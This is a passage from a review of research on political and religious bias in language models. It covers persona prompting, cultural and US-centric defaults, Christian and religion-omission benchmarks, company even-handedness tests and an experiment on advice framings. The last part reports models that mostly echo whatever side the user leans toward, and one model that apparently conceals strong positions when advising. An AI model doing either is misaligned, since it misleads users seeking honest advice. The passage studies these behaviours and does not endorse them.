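Some combinations of views were harder to reach than others. In two follow-up experiments, Bućan and colleagues wrote personas of around 200 words that took a position on two axes, such as a "Faithful Distributist", who combines left-wing economics with traditional values, and an "Open-Market Modernist", who combines free markets with progressive values. All seven models got closer to the targets for the more familiar pairings, left with progressive and right with traditional. The average advantage ranged from 5.8 to 12.9 points across models.

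The researchers also joined each model's average positions for the four personas into a four-sided shape and measured how much of the political map it covered. On the map of economics and society, the shapes covered from 10.6% (DeepSeek) to 32.9% (Grok). Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini had the smallest shapes on both maps the researchers tried, so they stayed relatively close to their defaults when a persona combined two positions.

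The questionnaire may cause some of this, because an item can count towards more than one axis. If supporting a policy moves the score both left and towards progress, even a person who sincerely combines left-wing economics with traditional values will find it hard to score near the extremes on both axes. To measure how much of the shortfall comes from the models, researchers would need to give the test to people with such views.

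### Short descriptions in very large numbers

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested much shorter personas. Seven open-weight models answered the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 personas from PersonaHub, a collection of invented people and organisations such as "a Sri Lankan national-level coach of athletics". Most of the descriptions are not overtly political, so the models had to infer political views from details such as a job or hobby.

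In every model, most personas scored in the libertarian-left quadrant, where the models also tend to score by default. Across all personas, the smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, covered 14% to 35% of the map, and the three larger models, with at least 70 billion, covered 37% to 49%. Coverage measures range, not accuracy, because the personas are invented and nobody knows how they would really answer. In the Llama and Qwen models with reported results by theme, personas connected with business scored further right than average and those connected with history scored further left. A historian persona can therefore shift a model's political answers even if the prompt never mentions politics.

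The researchers then added "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every description. The right-authoritarian label moved all seven models in the intended direction on both axes. The left-libertarian label moved all three larger models as intended, but it moved three of the four smaller ones to the economic right. The word "libertarian" might explain this rightward shift, because Americans often use it for people who favour free markets. The models' starting position on the left can't explain the shift, though it did give them less room to move further left.

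Any explanation of the small models' shifts seems premature given an earlier experiment. *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection, label and four small models. The table compares the average economic shifts, with negative numbers indicating a move to the left.

| Model | 2024 study | 2025 study |
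|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −2.18 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.16 | −0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.15 | +2.83 |
| Zephyr 7B | −1.99 | +1.12 |

The direction changed for all four models. The later study used cleaned-up persona descriptions, and other details of the prompt may have differed too. With 200,000 personas, random error in these averages is tiny, but all the personas share one prompt template, so adding more would not correct any bias the template introduces. The rightward and authoritarian shifts under the opposite label appeared in both studies, so they are more trustworthy.

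### The centrist persona

Debevc and colleagues found that models given a centrist persona stayed relatively close to their position on the political map with no persona. They suggest that the models in effect treat their default stance as centrist, even though that stance leans libertarian-left in the larger models.

The centrist persona changed how strongly Gemma 3 27B answered much more than it changed the direction of the individual answers. Compared with no persona, the share of answers that were "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" fell from 61% to 21% on the economic propositions and from 57% to 26% on the social ones. The share of economic answers that pointed left fell from 71% to 64%, and the share of social answers that pointed towards liberty rose from 70% to 71%.

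So the model expressed much the same opinions, but more mildly. Its idea of what centrists think may lean left, or it may have treated "centrist" as an instruction about tone and kept its default opinions. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking the model to estimate how self-described centrists answer each proposition. If its estimates were accurate but its answers as a centrist still leaned left, the model would have accurate information about centrists' views but not use it when answering as one.

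### Personas compared with real people

Distance on a political map does not show whether a persona's answers resemble those of the people it describes. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, tested this resemblance by building 14,000 personas from participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini received each person's details, including personal values, and answered 15 attitude questions that the person had also answered.

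The persona details explained 19% of the variance in people's answers, but 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. People with the same background and values disagree about many things, but the models gave nearly everyone with a given profile the answer typical of that profile. Asking the models again added little variation, only 12% of what the profile left unexplained in people's answers.

The models' answers correlated with those of the matching individuals at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Even the researchers' own estimate of the typical answer for each profile correlated with individuals' answers at only 0.44. The models did worse than that estimate, but most of the gap between their scores and a perfect correlation reflects differences between people that profiles of this kind don't record.

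Suchecki and Florès also estimate that people's answers to the 15 questions varied along nearly ten independent dimensions, and the models' answers along about five. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable part of Gemini's answers, about 70% of GPT-5-mini's, and about a third of people's. When the researchers removed the most influential detail from the personas, the next most influential one took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. A model like this can reproduce differences between broad groups fairly well while exaggerating how much a person's profile determines their opinions.

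Persona prompts work less well for people whose views are unusual for their group. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) studied personas in which one trait makes another less likely, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Models were 9.7% less steerable towards these personas than towards more typical ones, and sometimes wrote the group's stereotypical view instead of the one in the prompt. Missing information doesn't explain this, because the prompt states the unusual view. Models trained on human feedback were easier to steer overall, but they gave a less varied picture of each persona's views.

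Researchers distinguish between misstating a group's typical views and failing to show the variety within the group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, found both problems in four models, using studies with 3,200 participants and 16 demographic identities. They also warn that prompting a model with an identity can imply that the identity determines what a person thinks. The variance figures from the European study measure much the same lack of variety in newer models.

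A persona can also become a caricature, in which the person's identity crowds out the subject. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 wrote about computers and electronics. It discussed the technology when writing as "a person", but concentrated on identity and activism when writing as a nonbinary person.

Their test for caricature has two parts. They first train a classifier to tell the persona's texts from those of an unspecified "person" on the same topic. If it can't, the persona has made no detectable difference and there is no caricature. If it can, they measure exaggeration by placing the texts on a line between two reference points. A score of 0 means that the persona writes about the topic as "a person" would, and a score of 1 means that it writes as it does when the prompt gives no topic at all. With s for the position of a set of texts on this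 line, the formula is

exaggeration = (s(persona on topic) − s("person" on topic)) / (s(persona, no topic) − s("person" on topic))

If the three positions are 0.4 for the persona on computers, 0.1 for "a person" on computers and 0.5 for the persona with no topic, the score is (0.4 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.75. The persona's answer about computers is therefore three quarters of the way from "a person" discussing computers to the persona discussing itself.

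Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 was most prone to caricature when it portrayed political and marginalised groups and when the topic was general and uncontroversial. Their method compares the model's outputs only with each other, so it can detect when a persona's identity dominates a text but can't show how members of that group would write about the topic.

### Why a persona can fail

A model may play a persona badly because it doesn't know what such people think, because it knows but resists the role, or because the prompt didn't convey what the researchers meant. Three follow-up checks would help distinguish these causes, and the table shows the results expected from each cause.

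| Cause | Estimating the group's answers | Rewording the label | Supplying the beliefs in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Wrong | Little change | Helps |
| Resistance | Right | Little change | Helps little |
| Poor prompt | Right | Helps | Helps |

The causes can overlap, and a detailed statement of offensive beliefs may provoke more resistance than a label does. This makes it hard to interpret OpinionQA's finding that naming a group brought models' answers only modestly closer to the group's, since OpinionQA didn't include all three checks.

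In the attitude questionnaires that Luz de Araujo and Roth used, few personas scored much above 3 out of 5 for racist beliefs, but GPT-3.5 scored 4.08 as Adolf Hitler and 4.61 as Benito Mussolini. If another model scored near the middle of the scale when answering as Hitler, ignorance would be a poor explanation, because every large model has information about what Hitler believed.

The authoritarian-left persona that Debevc and colleagues tested is a more difficult case. Excluding the smallest model, which answered at random, 74% of the economic answers pointed left as intended, but only 48% of the social answers pointed towards authority, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Explicit refusals do not explain the social result, since they appeared in just 0.04% of the models' written explanations on the social propositions.

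Some of those explanations suggest a problem with the scoring. When playing the authoritarian left, Gemma 3 27B rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality, and rejected "an eye for an eye" by arguing that crime has social causes. The test counts both answers as libertarian, but many committed socialists who favour a strong state would probably give the same answers for the same reasons. If so, the test marked the model wrong for playing the role correctly.

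## Religion and culture when the question names neither

Most people who ask a model for advice don't write a persona prompt. Someone who asks in Turkish about a wedding gift probably wants an answer that fits Turkey, and a churchgoer who asks how to forgive a friend may want one that fits the church's teaching. If neither says so, the reply depends on which culture or religion, if any, the model adopts by default.

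### The same question with and without a country

A clean way to separate what a model knows about a culture from what it uses by default is to ask the same question twice and name the culture only once. Veselovsky and colleagues did this in April 2025 with seven models, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Their test has nearly 12,000 questions about the United States, France, Russia, Turkey and Bangladesh. Each question offers an American option and one from another country. In one, the model chooses whether the user's name is more likely to be Sergey or Bill. The explicit version begins with a sentence such as "I live in Russia." In the implicit version, the only clue to the country is the language of the question.

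The explicit-implicit gap is how much better a model does in English with the country named than in the local language without it. The gap was smaller in larger models but did not disappear. It was 35 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for Gemma 2 27B, and 37 for the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B and 20 for the post-trained 70B.

The size of the gap also depends on the question. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B picked the local option. Random guessing would pick it 50% of the time.

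| Type of question | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| The user's city | 42.6% | 100% |
| The user's name | 60.7% | 90.9% |
| Food, drink, traditions and laws | 55.7% | 78.6% |
| Customs, from an existing test called CulturalBench | 75.2% | 86.0% |

The questions about cities barely test culture, because choosing Istanbul over Chicago takes only basic geography once the prompt says that the user lives in Turkey. The gaps of 11 and 23 points on customs, food and laws are better evidence that the model has cultural knowledge it doesn't use.

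Part of the gap may also be reasonable uncertainty about where the user is. Gemma 2 9B picked the American option only 60% of the time when the question was in English and named no country, compared with 90% when the prompt mentioned the United States. People write in English worldwide, so it is weak evidence of a user's country. Turkish is much stronger evidence, but the model still picked the Turkish option only 56% of the time without further context.

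A single local word, such as the name of a dish, closed much of the gap. Users often mention such words in passing, so a test with no local words may exaggerate how often models miss a user's culture in conversation.

Naming the country made the texts more uniform and stereotyped, to a degree that varied between models. In replies to 24 open requests, such as for a recipe or a bedtime story, it raised the average similarity between Gemma 2 9B's texts from 0.337 to 0.368, but between GPT-4o's only from 0.317 to 0.324. GPT-4o also compared pairs of Gemma's texts for stereotypes and for faithfulness to the culture. In Turkish, naming the country raised the faithfulness score from 0.083 to 0.267, but also raised the stereotype score from 0.003 to 0.222, much as persona prompts can produce caricatures. These scores are one model's judgements, and the researchers recommend asking people from the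 cultures concerned.

### Facts that depend on an unstated place

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) studied the implicit condition on a larger scale. Its dataset, LocQA, has 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "What is the national emergency phone number?" The researchers had the questions translated into 12 languages and collected the correct answers for 49 places, 2,156 answers in all. They put the questions to 32 models with no other text in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified which places' answers each reply contained, and it agreed with human checkers on 92% of a sample of 80.

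The main measure covers the 11 languages other than English:

US bias = share of replies containing the American answer − share expected by coincidence

The second term is needed because countries sometimes share an answer. For example, the legal drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian may be giving the correct answer for Indonesia. On average, 50% of replies contained the American answer. Coincidence accounted for 26 points of that, which leaves a bias of 24 points. The bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

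Much of this bias consists of extra information. In 17.5% of replies, the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one. One reply in Korean, for example, listed the dialling codes of South Korea, the United States and Japan. In another 8.7%, it chose an answer that matched the American one but was valid in only some of the places where people speak the language. The emergency number 911, for instance, works in Mexico but not in Spain. The most serious error for a user, giving the American answer in place of the local one, occurred in only 6.5% of replies, far below the headline figure.

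Post-training increased the US bias in every model family compared. It also made models list more answers per question, and the two increases were closely correlated (0.95). Training for helpfulness apparently leads models to hedge by naming several countries, and the United States is usually one of them. The longer lists also tended to reduce the base models' bias towards populous countries within a language.

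When the prompt named the place, the stronger models made few mistakes. But among those that were right more than 70% of the time, more accurate models gave the American answer in a larger share of their errors (a correlation of 0.64).

LocQA tests facts, not values, as Mor-Lan and colleagues acknowledge. If a model gives a Spaniard the American emergency number, anyone can check that the answer is wrong. There is no answer key for a model that recommends a therapist to someone who would rather see a priest, so researchers have to decide what a good reply would contain before they can score the model's.

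### One set of questions, two rubrics

Skytland and colleagues tested 20 models on their Christian flourishing benchmark, which the technology company Gloo published in April 2026. Its 807 questions cover seven areas of life. About 57% call for judgement, and the rest have correct answers. The researchers did not prompt the models to take a Christian view. Other language models then scored the replies from 0 to 100 under two rubrics, a general one meant to suit people of many outlooks and a Christian one based on beliefs that the major churches share.

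The average score was 78 under the general rubric and 61 under the Christian one. The gap was largest on faith.

| Area of life | Fall in points | General rubric | Christian rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith | 31 | 79 | 48 |
| Happiness | 21 | 82 | 61 |
| Meaning | 19 | 74 | 55 |
| Finances | 16 | 83 | 67 |
| Relationships | 11 | 84 | 73 |
| Character | 10 | 66 | 56 |
| Health | 5 | 80 | 75 |

The researchers call the models' default "procedural secularism" and define it by three features. The replies avoid explicit commitments about God or ultimate reality, put individual autonomy and subjective well-being first, and use the language of therapy or moral consensus. The reply that recommended forgiveness for the user's own healing has all three. It scored low under the Christian rubric because it treated forgiveness as a way of coping rather than a moral obligation and mentioned neither Scripture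 nor reconciliation.

In another example, a user with a successful career complains of persistent emptiness. The typical reply suggests mentoring, journaling, a therapist and reflection on one's core values. The reply that scores higher on the Christian rubric quotes Augustine on the restless heart and says that purpose comes from God and is not something people create for themselves. The two replies differ on where purpose comes from, not just in vocabulary.

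The 17-point fall measures how much less the Christian rubric rewards replies that nobody asked to be Christian. It doesn't mean that the models did anything differently. The rubric gives credit for bringing faith into questions on other subjects, so a secular financial adviser would lose points. The researchers attribute the fall on finances to replies that gave competent budgeting advice but rarely mentioned stewardship, generosity or trust in God.

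The paper is inconsistent about whether the Christian rubric is also harder to satisfy. The results section calls it "stricter", but an appendix says it is better understood as a different lens. Scoring replies written by pastors under both rubrics would help settle this. If those replies lost about as many points under the general rubric as secular replies lose under the Christian one, the rubrics would differ in outlook and not in difficulty. The published results cover only the models' default replies.

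It is also unclear how much the rubric depends on religious wording. According to another appendix, a reply can score highly without citing the Bible if its reasoning is Christian. Yet the researchers fault the forgiveness reply for not citing Scripture. They also list "implicit alignment", advice that fits Christian values but lacks theological grounding, among three recurring patterns in the models' replies. Some of the drop in scores may therefore come from advice that Christians would accept but would word differently.

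Llama 3.1 8B fell the least, by 10 points, but had the lowest score under both rubrics, 51 under the first and 41 under the second, so a small fall doesn't mean a model is more Christian either.

### The condition that nobody ran

Skytland and colleagues state that models can produce confessional content when a prompt asks for it. The study has no measured condition to support this. In their plans for future work, they describe it as an open question whether an instruction to respond from a Christian perspective would materially improve the scores, and they propose comparing "latent" with "instructed" alignment. That comparison would be the religious equivalent of the explicit-implicit gap:

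gap = Christian-rubric score with the instruction − Christian-rubric score without it

Suppose a model scores 48 on faith by default. That score alone doesn't show whether the model can reason in Christian terms. If an instruction to answer as a Christian raised the score to 85, the model would know how to give the Christian answer, and the low score would reflect its default. If the score rose only to 52, the model would probably lack the ability to reason in Christian terms, and changing its default would achieve little.

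The researchers nevertheless conclude in the abstract that the shortfall comes from training objectives and not from a technical limitation. They report high scores on factual questions, which is evidence that the models aren't simply ignorant of Christianity. But they publish only combined scores, so readers can't check how much of the fall came from questions of judgement. Knowing facts about a religion is also different from being able to apply its teaching to somebody's marriage or debts.

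Graham and Noble (2026), in *Benchmark Chrétien de l’IA 2026*, come closer to the missing comparison. They tested 46 models for the French-language evangelical network Évangile 21 and report that scores on ethics change significantly when the question includes "according to Christianity" or "in Christianity". Here the wording of the question varies, so the models must have answered differently. But a significant change in scores doesn't show that Christians of different churches would accept the new answers as their own.

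The scoring of Gloo's benchmark raises further doubts. In an exploratory check, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ranked the tested models similarly, but both judges come from OpenAI and may make the same errors. The researchers consulted human experts on the questions but list human validation of the scoring as future work. They have not released the full set of questions or the models' replies.

Gloo also has a commercial interest in the result. Axios' *Boulder-based Gloo evaluates AI on faith values* (2026) reports that the company builds data and AI tools for faith-based organisations and wants to shape how developers train AI for religious settings. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Insights Report* cites the scores as further support for AI systems built around particular worldviews. Gloo's interest doesn't make the scores wrong, but it is a good reason to include the instructed condition, because a large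 improvement from one added sentence would weaken the case for a specialised product.

### How often religion comes up at all

In May 2026, Wingate and colleagues published a benchmark of 150 questions on subjects such as grief, marriage, honesty and addiction. None of the questions mentions religion, and most come from real conversations with ChatGPT. To avoid judging theology, the researchers scored only whether a reply mentioned religion. Even a passing reference to a religious idea, practice or leader was supposed to earn full credit. Across 27 models, only about 8% of replies earned it.

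The researchers asked 1,125 Americans to rate how likely an answer to each question was to refer to religion. The ratings averaged about 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means "maybe". Religious people gave higher ratings, but non-religious people also gave moderate ones.

The gap between people and models on this benchmark is partly a result of how the questions were chosen. The researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which people's expectations and the models' behaviour differed most. Earlier, when drawing questions from the ChatGPT conversations, they had used language models to select those that would be hard to answer well without mentioning religion or spirituality. The 8% figure therefore comes from questions chosen to expose omissions, and the rate for everyday advice in general could be higher. Across all 343 questions, models were only slightly more likely to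 mention religion where people expected it more (a correlation of 0.26). This is better evidence of a mismatch because it doesn't depend on the final selection.

The survey's wording probably raised expectations too. It introduced the items as "ethical, moral or religious questions" that might come up between "two ordinary people", which put religion in respondents' minds and didn't mention a chatbot. People may expect a neighbour to bring up church but not want software to do so, and the survey asked only what they expected, not what they wanted.

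Two of the published examples show how hard omission is to judge. In the first, a user had made many mistakes in the past year, and GPT-5.4 suggested sorting them into groups and apologising where possible. It added that a therapist, counsellor, "spiritual advisor" or mentor might help. The judge model gave this reply no credit for religion, although a spiritual adviser arguably counts as a religious leader, so the judge was sometimes stricter than intended. In the second, a user asked how old the universe is, and GPT-5.4 gave the scientific estimate of about 13.8 billion years. The researchers note that the reply left out creation narratives, but many users would consider it complete.

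The paper also gives conflicting accounts of which topics most often lead models to mention religion. The abstract and discussion say models mention it more readily on abstract questions about death and meaning than on practical ones such as grief. The results section reports higher scores for grief and happiness than for meaning and purpose, so the overall rate is more reliable than either pattern.

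### Advice on changing religion

Questions about conversion name two religions but don't say which one the model should speak for. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts in which a user who has belonged to one religion all their life feels drawn to another and asks for the model's thoughts. The 14 religious categories, which included atheists and agnostics, made 182 ordered pairs. Twenty models answered the prompt for each pair, producing 3,640 replies. GPT-5.4 rated each reply from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). On a sample of 28 replies, its ratings agreed closely with those of six people.

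For each religion, the researchers calculated

preference = average rating for joining − average rating for leaving

If a model's replies average 5 for people joining a religion and 4 for people leaving it, its preference for that religion is +1. A model that encourages every change equally, or always urges caution, has a preference of zero for every religion. The measure therefore separates a model's general attitude to conversion from its treatment of particular religions. Claude models tended to discourage change, while the other models tended to encourage it.

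All 20 models favoured Catholicism and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses. On average, they also favoured the Bahá'í and Sikh faiths and disfavoured atheism and agnosticism. They supported both joining and leaving either of the last two, but supported leaving more. A simple secular bias would not easily explain this, since it should produce more support for joining. Grok 4.20 treated religions least evenly. Changes in wording, such as "I have decided" in place of "I am feeling drawn", affected the ratings but left the pattern largely intact, though the researchers checked this with only three models and four religions.

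Israelsen and colleagues decline to call the unequal advice biased, because the differences can be justified. When a Protestant was considering becoming a Jehovah's Witness, GPT-5.4 warned about limited tolerance of dissent and the shunning of people who leave. Both are relevant to anyone thinking of joining, and a friend might mention them too. Advice may also differ because some religions don't seek or accept converts.

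Facts about a religion, such as what it demands of its members, are the same whichever model describes it, however, so they can't explain why the models often disagreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured Buddhism, while GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and two others strongly disfavoured it. The choice of religions accounted for 30% of the variation in ratings, and the way particular models treated particular religions accounted for another 21%. The researchers suspect that post-training explains much of that 21%, but they didn't compare base models with post-trained ones.

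### Whether leaving religion out is neutral

Wingate and colleagues argue that advice about grief has to recommend something, and that a reply which suggests a therapist and meditation but no priest or prayer favors some resources over others, even if nobody intended it to. They found almost no mention of religion in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on how their models should behave. They suspect that the models' omission of religion is a by-product of training and don't regard it as hostility. Since most people identify with a religion, omitting it could make a common way of coping with life seem marginal.

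Skytland and colleagues add that the effect could accumulate, and they compare it to catechesis, the teaching of a faith through repeated instruction. They think someone who receives therapeutic reasons for every moral decision may gradually start to think in those terms. Neither study measured any effect on users, so this remains a hypothesis.

One reason to leave religion out is that the user didn't bring it up. A person who wants help with depression and hasn't mentioned God may be an atheist, or may have left a church on bad terms. A reply that quotes the Bible assumes beliefs that person may not hold, and Wingate and colleagues accept that developers may reasonably worry about seeming to proselytise. The model would also have to choose a religion. Catholics were the largest religious group in the American survey, at 21.9%, so advice from any one tradition would not fit most users. Guessing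 from the user's country or language would risk repeating the stereotypes that Veselovsky and colleagues found. Users also couldn't count on even-handed treatment, because the models advised people so differently on conversion.

Defenders of the secular default can also argue that believers lose little by it. A Christian can take the advice to give forgiveness time and supply a Christian reason for it, whereas an atheist has no use for advice to pray. This argument works well for practical steps but less well when a reply also supplies the reason, as the forgiveness reply did by presenting forgiveness as good for the person who forgives. Many Christians would think that view of what forgiveness is for incomplete or mistaken. The reply about the age of the universe made no comparable claim about what the universe is for. Leaving religion out is therefore closest to neutral when a reply gives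 only facts and practical steps.

Secular advice doesn't prove that a model has a secular worldview. The eight models that Lopez-Sola and colleagues surveyed were divided over whether morality has a transcendent source, but all agreed that the highest state of consciousness transcends the ego, which is closer to mysticism than to secularism. The models had to choose from a list, so they may answer differently unprompted. Even so, "procedural" seems the more accurate part of Gloo's label, because the models follow secular conventions when they give advice but don't consistently deny the sacred when asked about it.

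Developers can have a model raise religion without preaching. Wingate and colleagues suggest that a model could mention religious support as one possibility among several, or ask whether the user would like a religious perspective. Either would give a non-religious user a few extra words to read and would let a religious user know the option exists. Graham and Noble consider the usual pluralism unhelpful as a default on basic questions of theology and ethics, but think a "principled pluralism" could be a significant improvement.

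Gloo's preference for AI built around a particular worldview also has Christian critics. In *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions* (Christian Daily International, 2026), Dennis P. Petri warns against technology tuned to the biases of one's own group and argues that people need tools that help them discover when they are wrong. The same objection would apply to a general-purpose model that answered every believer in the terms of their own church.

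## Arguing a side and giving advice

A student may ask a model for the best case against a wealth tax, while a voter may ask for help deciding whether to support one. Only the student has named a side, so a model could write equally good essays for and against the tax and still steer undecided voters one way. AI companies' own tests of political bias mostly compare how a model handles opposing requests, such as requests for these two essays.

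### Company tests of even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair covered one topic from opposing political positions, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. The model had to write persuasive essays and funny stories, assess evidence and sometimes give its opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies, counting a pair as even-handed if both replies were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. Three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly.

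| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

The first four scores are too close to rank the models. GPT-5 may also have been at a disadvantage, because Claude's system prompt included instructions on political even-handedness and GPT-5 had no system prompt. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

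A model can score well by arguing only for whichever side the user names. Anthropic separately measured how often replies acknowledged an opposing view, and found that only 46% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 35% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's did.

GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5's even-handedness grades 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. Despite this agreement between the models, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's results differed most for Llama 4.

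In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company instead varied the slant of the question. It wrote five versions for each of 100 topics, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One conservative version about the US border begins "Our country is being invaded", while the neutral version asks about security, humanitarian and economic concerns. GPT-5 graded each reply from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, and looked for five faults:

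- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing without a good reason

o3 and GPT-4o had the highest average bias scores, at 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models showed little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. They showed more bias on charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies to real users show signs of political bias, but most of ChatGPT's replies have nothing to do with politics.

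Neither company first established which side its models would take, so a good score could come from a model that sets its position aside or from one that has no position.

### Prompted and unprompted judgments in US procurement

President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), covers the language models that federal agencies buy. It bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end ...". A model may therefore write a partisan essay on request, but its developer may not deliberately give it a hidden partisan default.

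The word "intentionally" seems to exclude an unplanned lean that a model picks up from its training text. The exception may also cover more than answers on request, because vendors can meet the order's requirement for transparency about ideological judgments by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. A partisan default might then be acceptable under that rule if it is disclosed. But this is hard to reconcile with the same paragraph's requirement that models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools".

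The Office of Management and Budget's guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats the exception. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) gave its contracting officers instructions for applying the guidance.

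The Office of Management and Budget gives tests with paired political prompts as an example of the bias evaluations that agencies may ask vendors about. These tests only partly measure what the order restricts. The order allows judgments that the user prompts, such as those in a requested essay against a wealth tax. Advice to an undecided voter is closer to what the order restricts, and essays written on request are weak evidence of how a model gives advice.

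### One question in four framings

In their November 2026 experiment, Pradhan and colleagues compared the two kinds of request directly. They used 220 questions: 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI. Each question had two opposing one-sentence answers. They asked six models every question in four framings, starting a new conversation each time.

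| Framing | What the user asks for |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | The side the model would choose if it had to |
| Advocacy | The strongest good-faith argument for a named side, in the first person |
| Hypothetical | Help thinking through a question someone has asked the user, who leans towards a named side |
| Advice | Help with the user's own decision, again with a stated lean |

The researchers treat the forced choice as the model's position. They asked for it six times per question and dropped the 13 of 1,320 cases in which a model's choices split evenly. In the other framings, they collected three replies for each side.

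Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol then judged which side each reply supported and how strongly, on a scale from −4 to +4. The researchers flipped the signs where necessary, so that a positive score always means support for the side the model had picked. Each question therefore has two scores in each framing: a, when the prompt names the model's own side, and b, when it names the other side. From these they calculate

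own influence: m = (a + b) / 2

ask influence: d = (a − b) / 2

Suppose a reply scores +3 when the user leans towards the model's side and −1 when the user leans the other way. The midpoint m is (3 − 1) / 2 = 1, which is one point towards the model's side. The shift d is (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, so the replies move two points from that midpoint in whichever direction the user leans.

A model that always backs the user completely has a d of 4 and an m of 0, which the researchers call compliance. One that always backs its own pick has an m of 4 and a d of 0, which they call conviction. If both numbers are close to zero, the model supports neither side.

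### Similar advocates, different advisers

In the advocacy framing, all six models argued for whichever side the prompt named. Across models and subjects, d averaged 3.87 and m was close to zero. The judges were told to ignore argument quality, so a model that argued firmly but badly for the side it disfavoured would still have scored close to 4. Anthropic's test partly fills this gap by comparing the depth and evidence of the two replies, but its published results are for other models.

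The models differed sharply when the user asked for help thinking a question through. The table shows their averages on the policy questions in the hypothetical framing.

| Model | Own influence (m) | Ask influence (d) | Strength of forced choice | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3.37 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 2.84 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 2.69 | 13% |
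| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 3.03 | 88% |

The average reply to each kind of user is m plus or minus d. Ministral averaged +3.34 with users who leaned towards its side and −2.74 with users who leaned the other way, so it mostly supported whatever the user already thought. Grok averaged +2.93 and +0.11 with the same two groups.

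Pradhan and colleagues describe Grok as overriding the user. It did so on student debt, where all six of its replies opened with "No" whichever way the user leaned. But its average of +0.11 with users who disagreed suggests that it gave way to them on other questions.

Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse look almost identical in the first two columns, but when forced to choose, Muse took strong positions on 73% of the policy questions, compared with 4% for Sonnet. The researchers conclude that Muse conceals strong positions while Sonnet withholds weak ones. Sonnet's positions are weak only relative to Muse's, since its average of 1.96 counts as moderate support on the judges' scale.

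Muse's behaviour on policy may also not be concealment. Its picks had no detectable effect on what it told users (its own influence was 0.04, with a 95% interval that includes zero), and many people would want that from a political adviser. Its strong forced choices could also reflect an answering habit rather than a view it holds.

Models favoured their own side least on policy and more than four times as strongly on moral dilemmas. In the advice framing, where the user had to make the decision, the models gave less weight to the user's preference (d fell by about half a point on average) and about the same weight to their own (m). Pradhan and colleagues think the higher stakes may explain this.

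Each framing used a single English template, with no paraphrases or longer conversations, so the wording could also explain the result. The system prompt was only "You are a helpful assistant", so users of the companies' own apps may see different results. In every advice prompt, the user said which way they were leaning, so the experiment doesn't show what advice an undecided user would get.

### What the model tells the user

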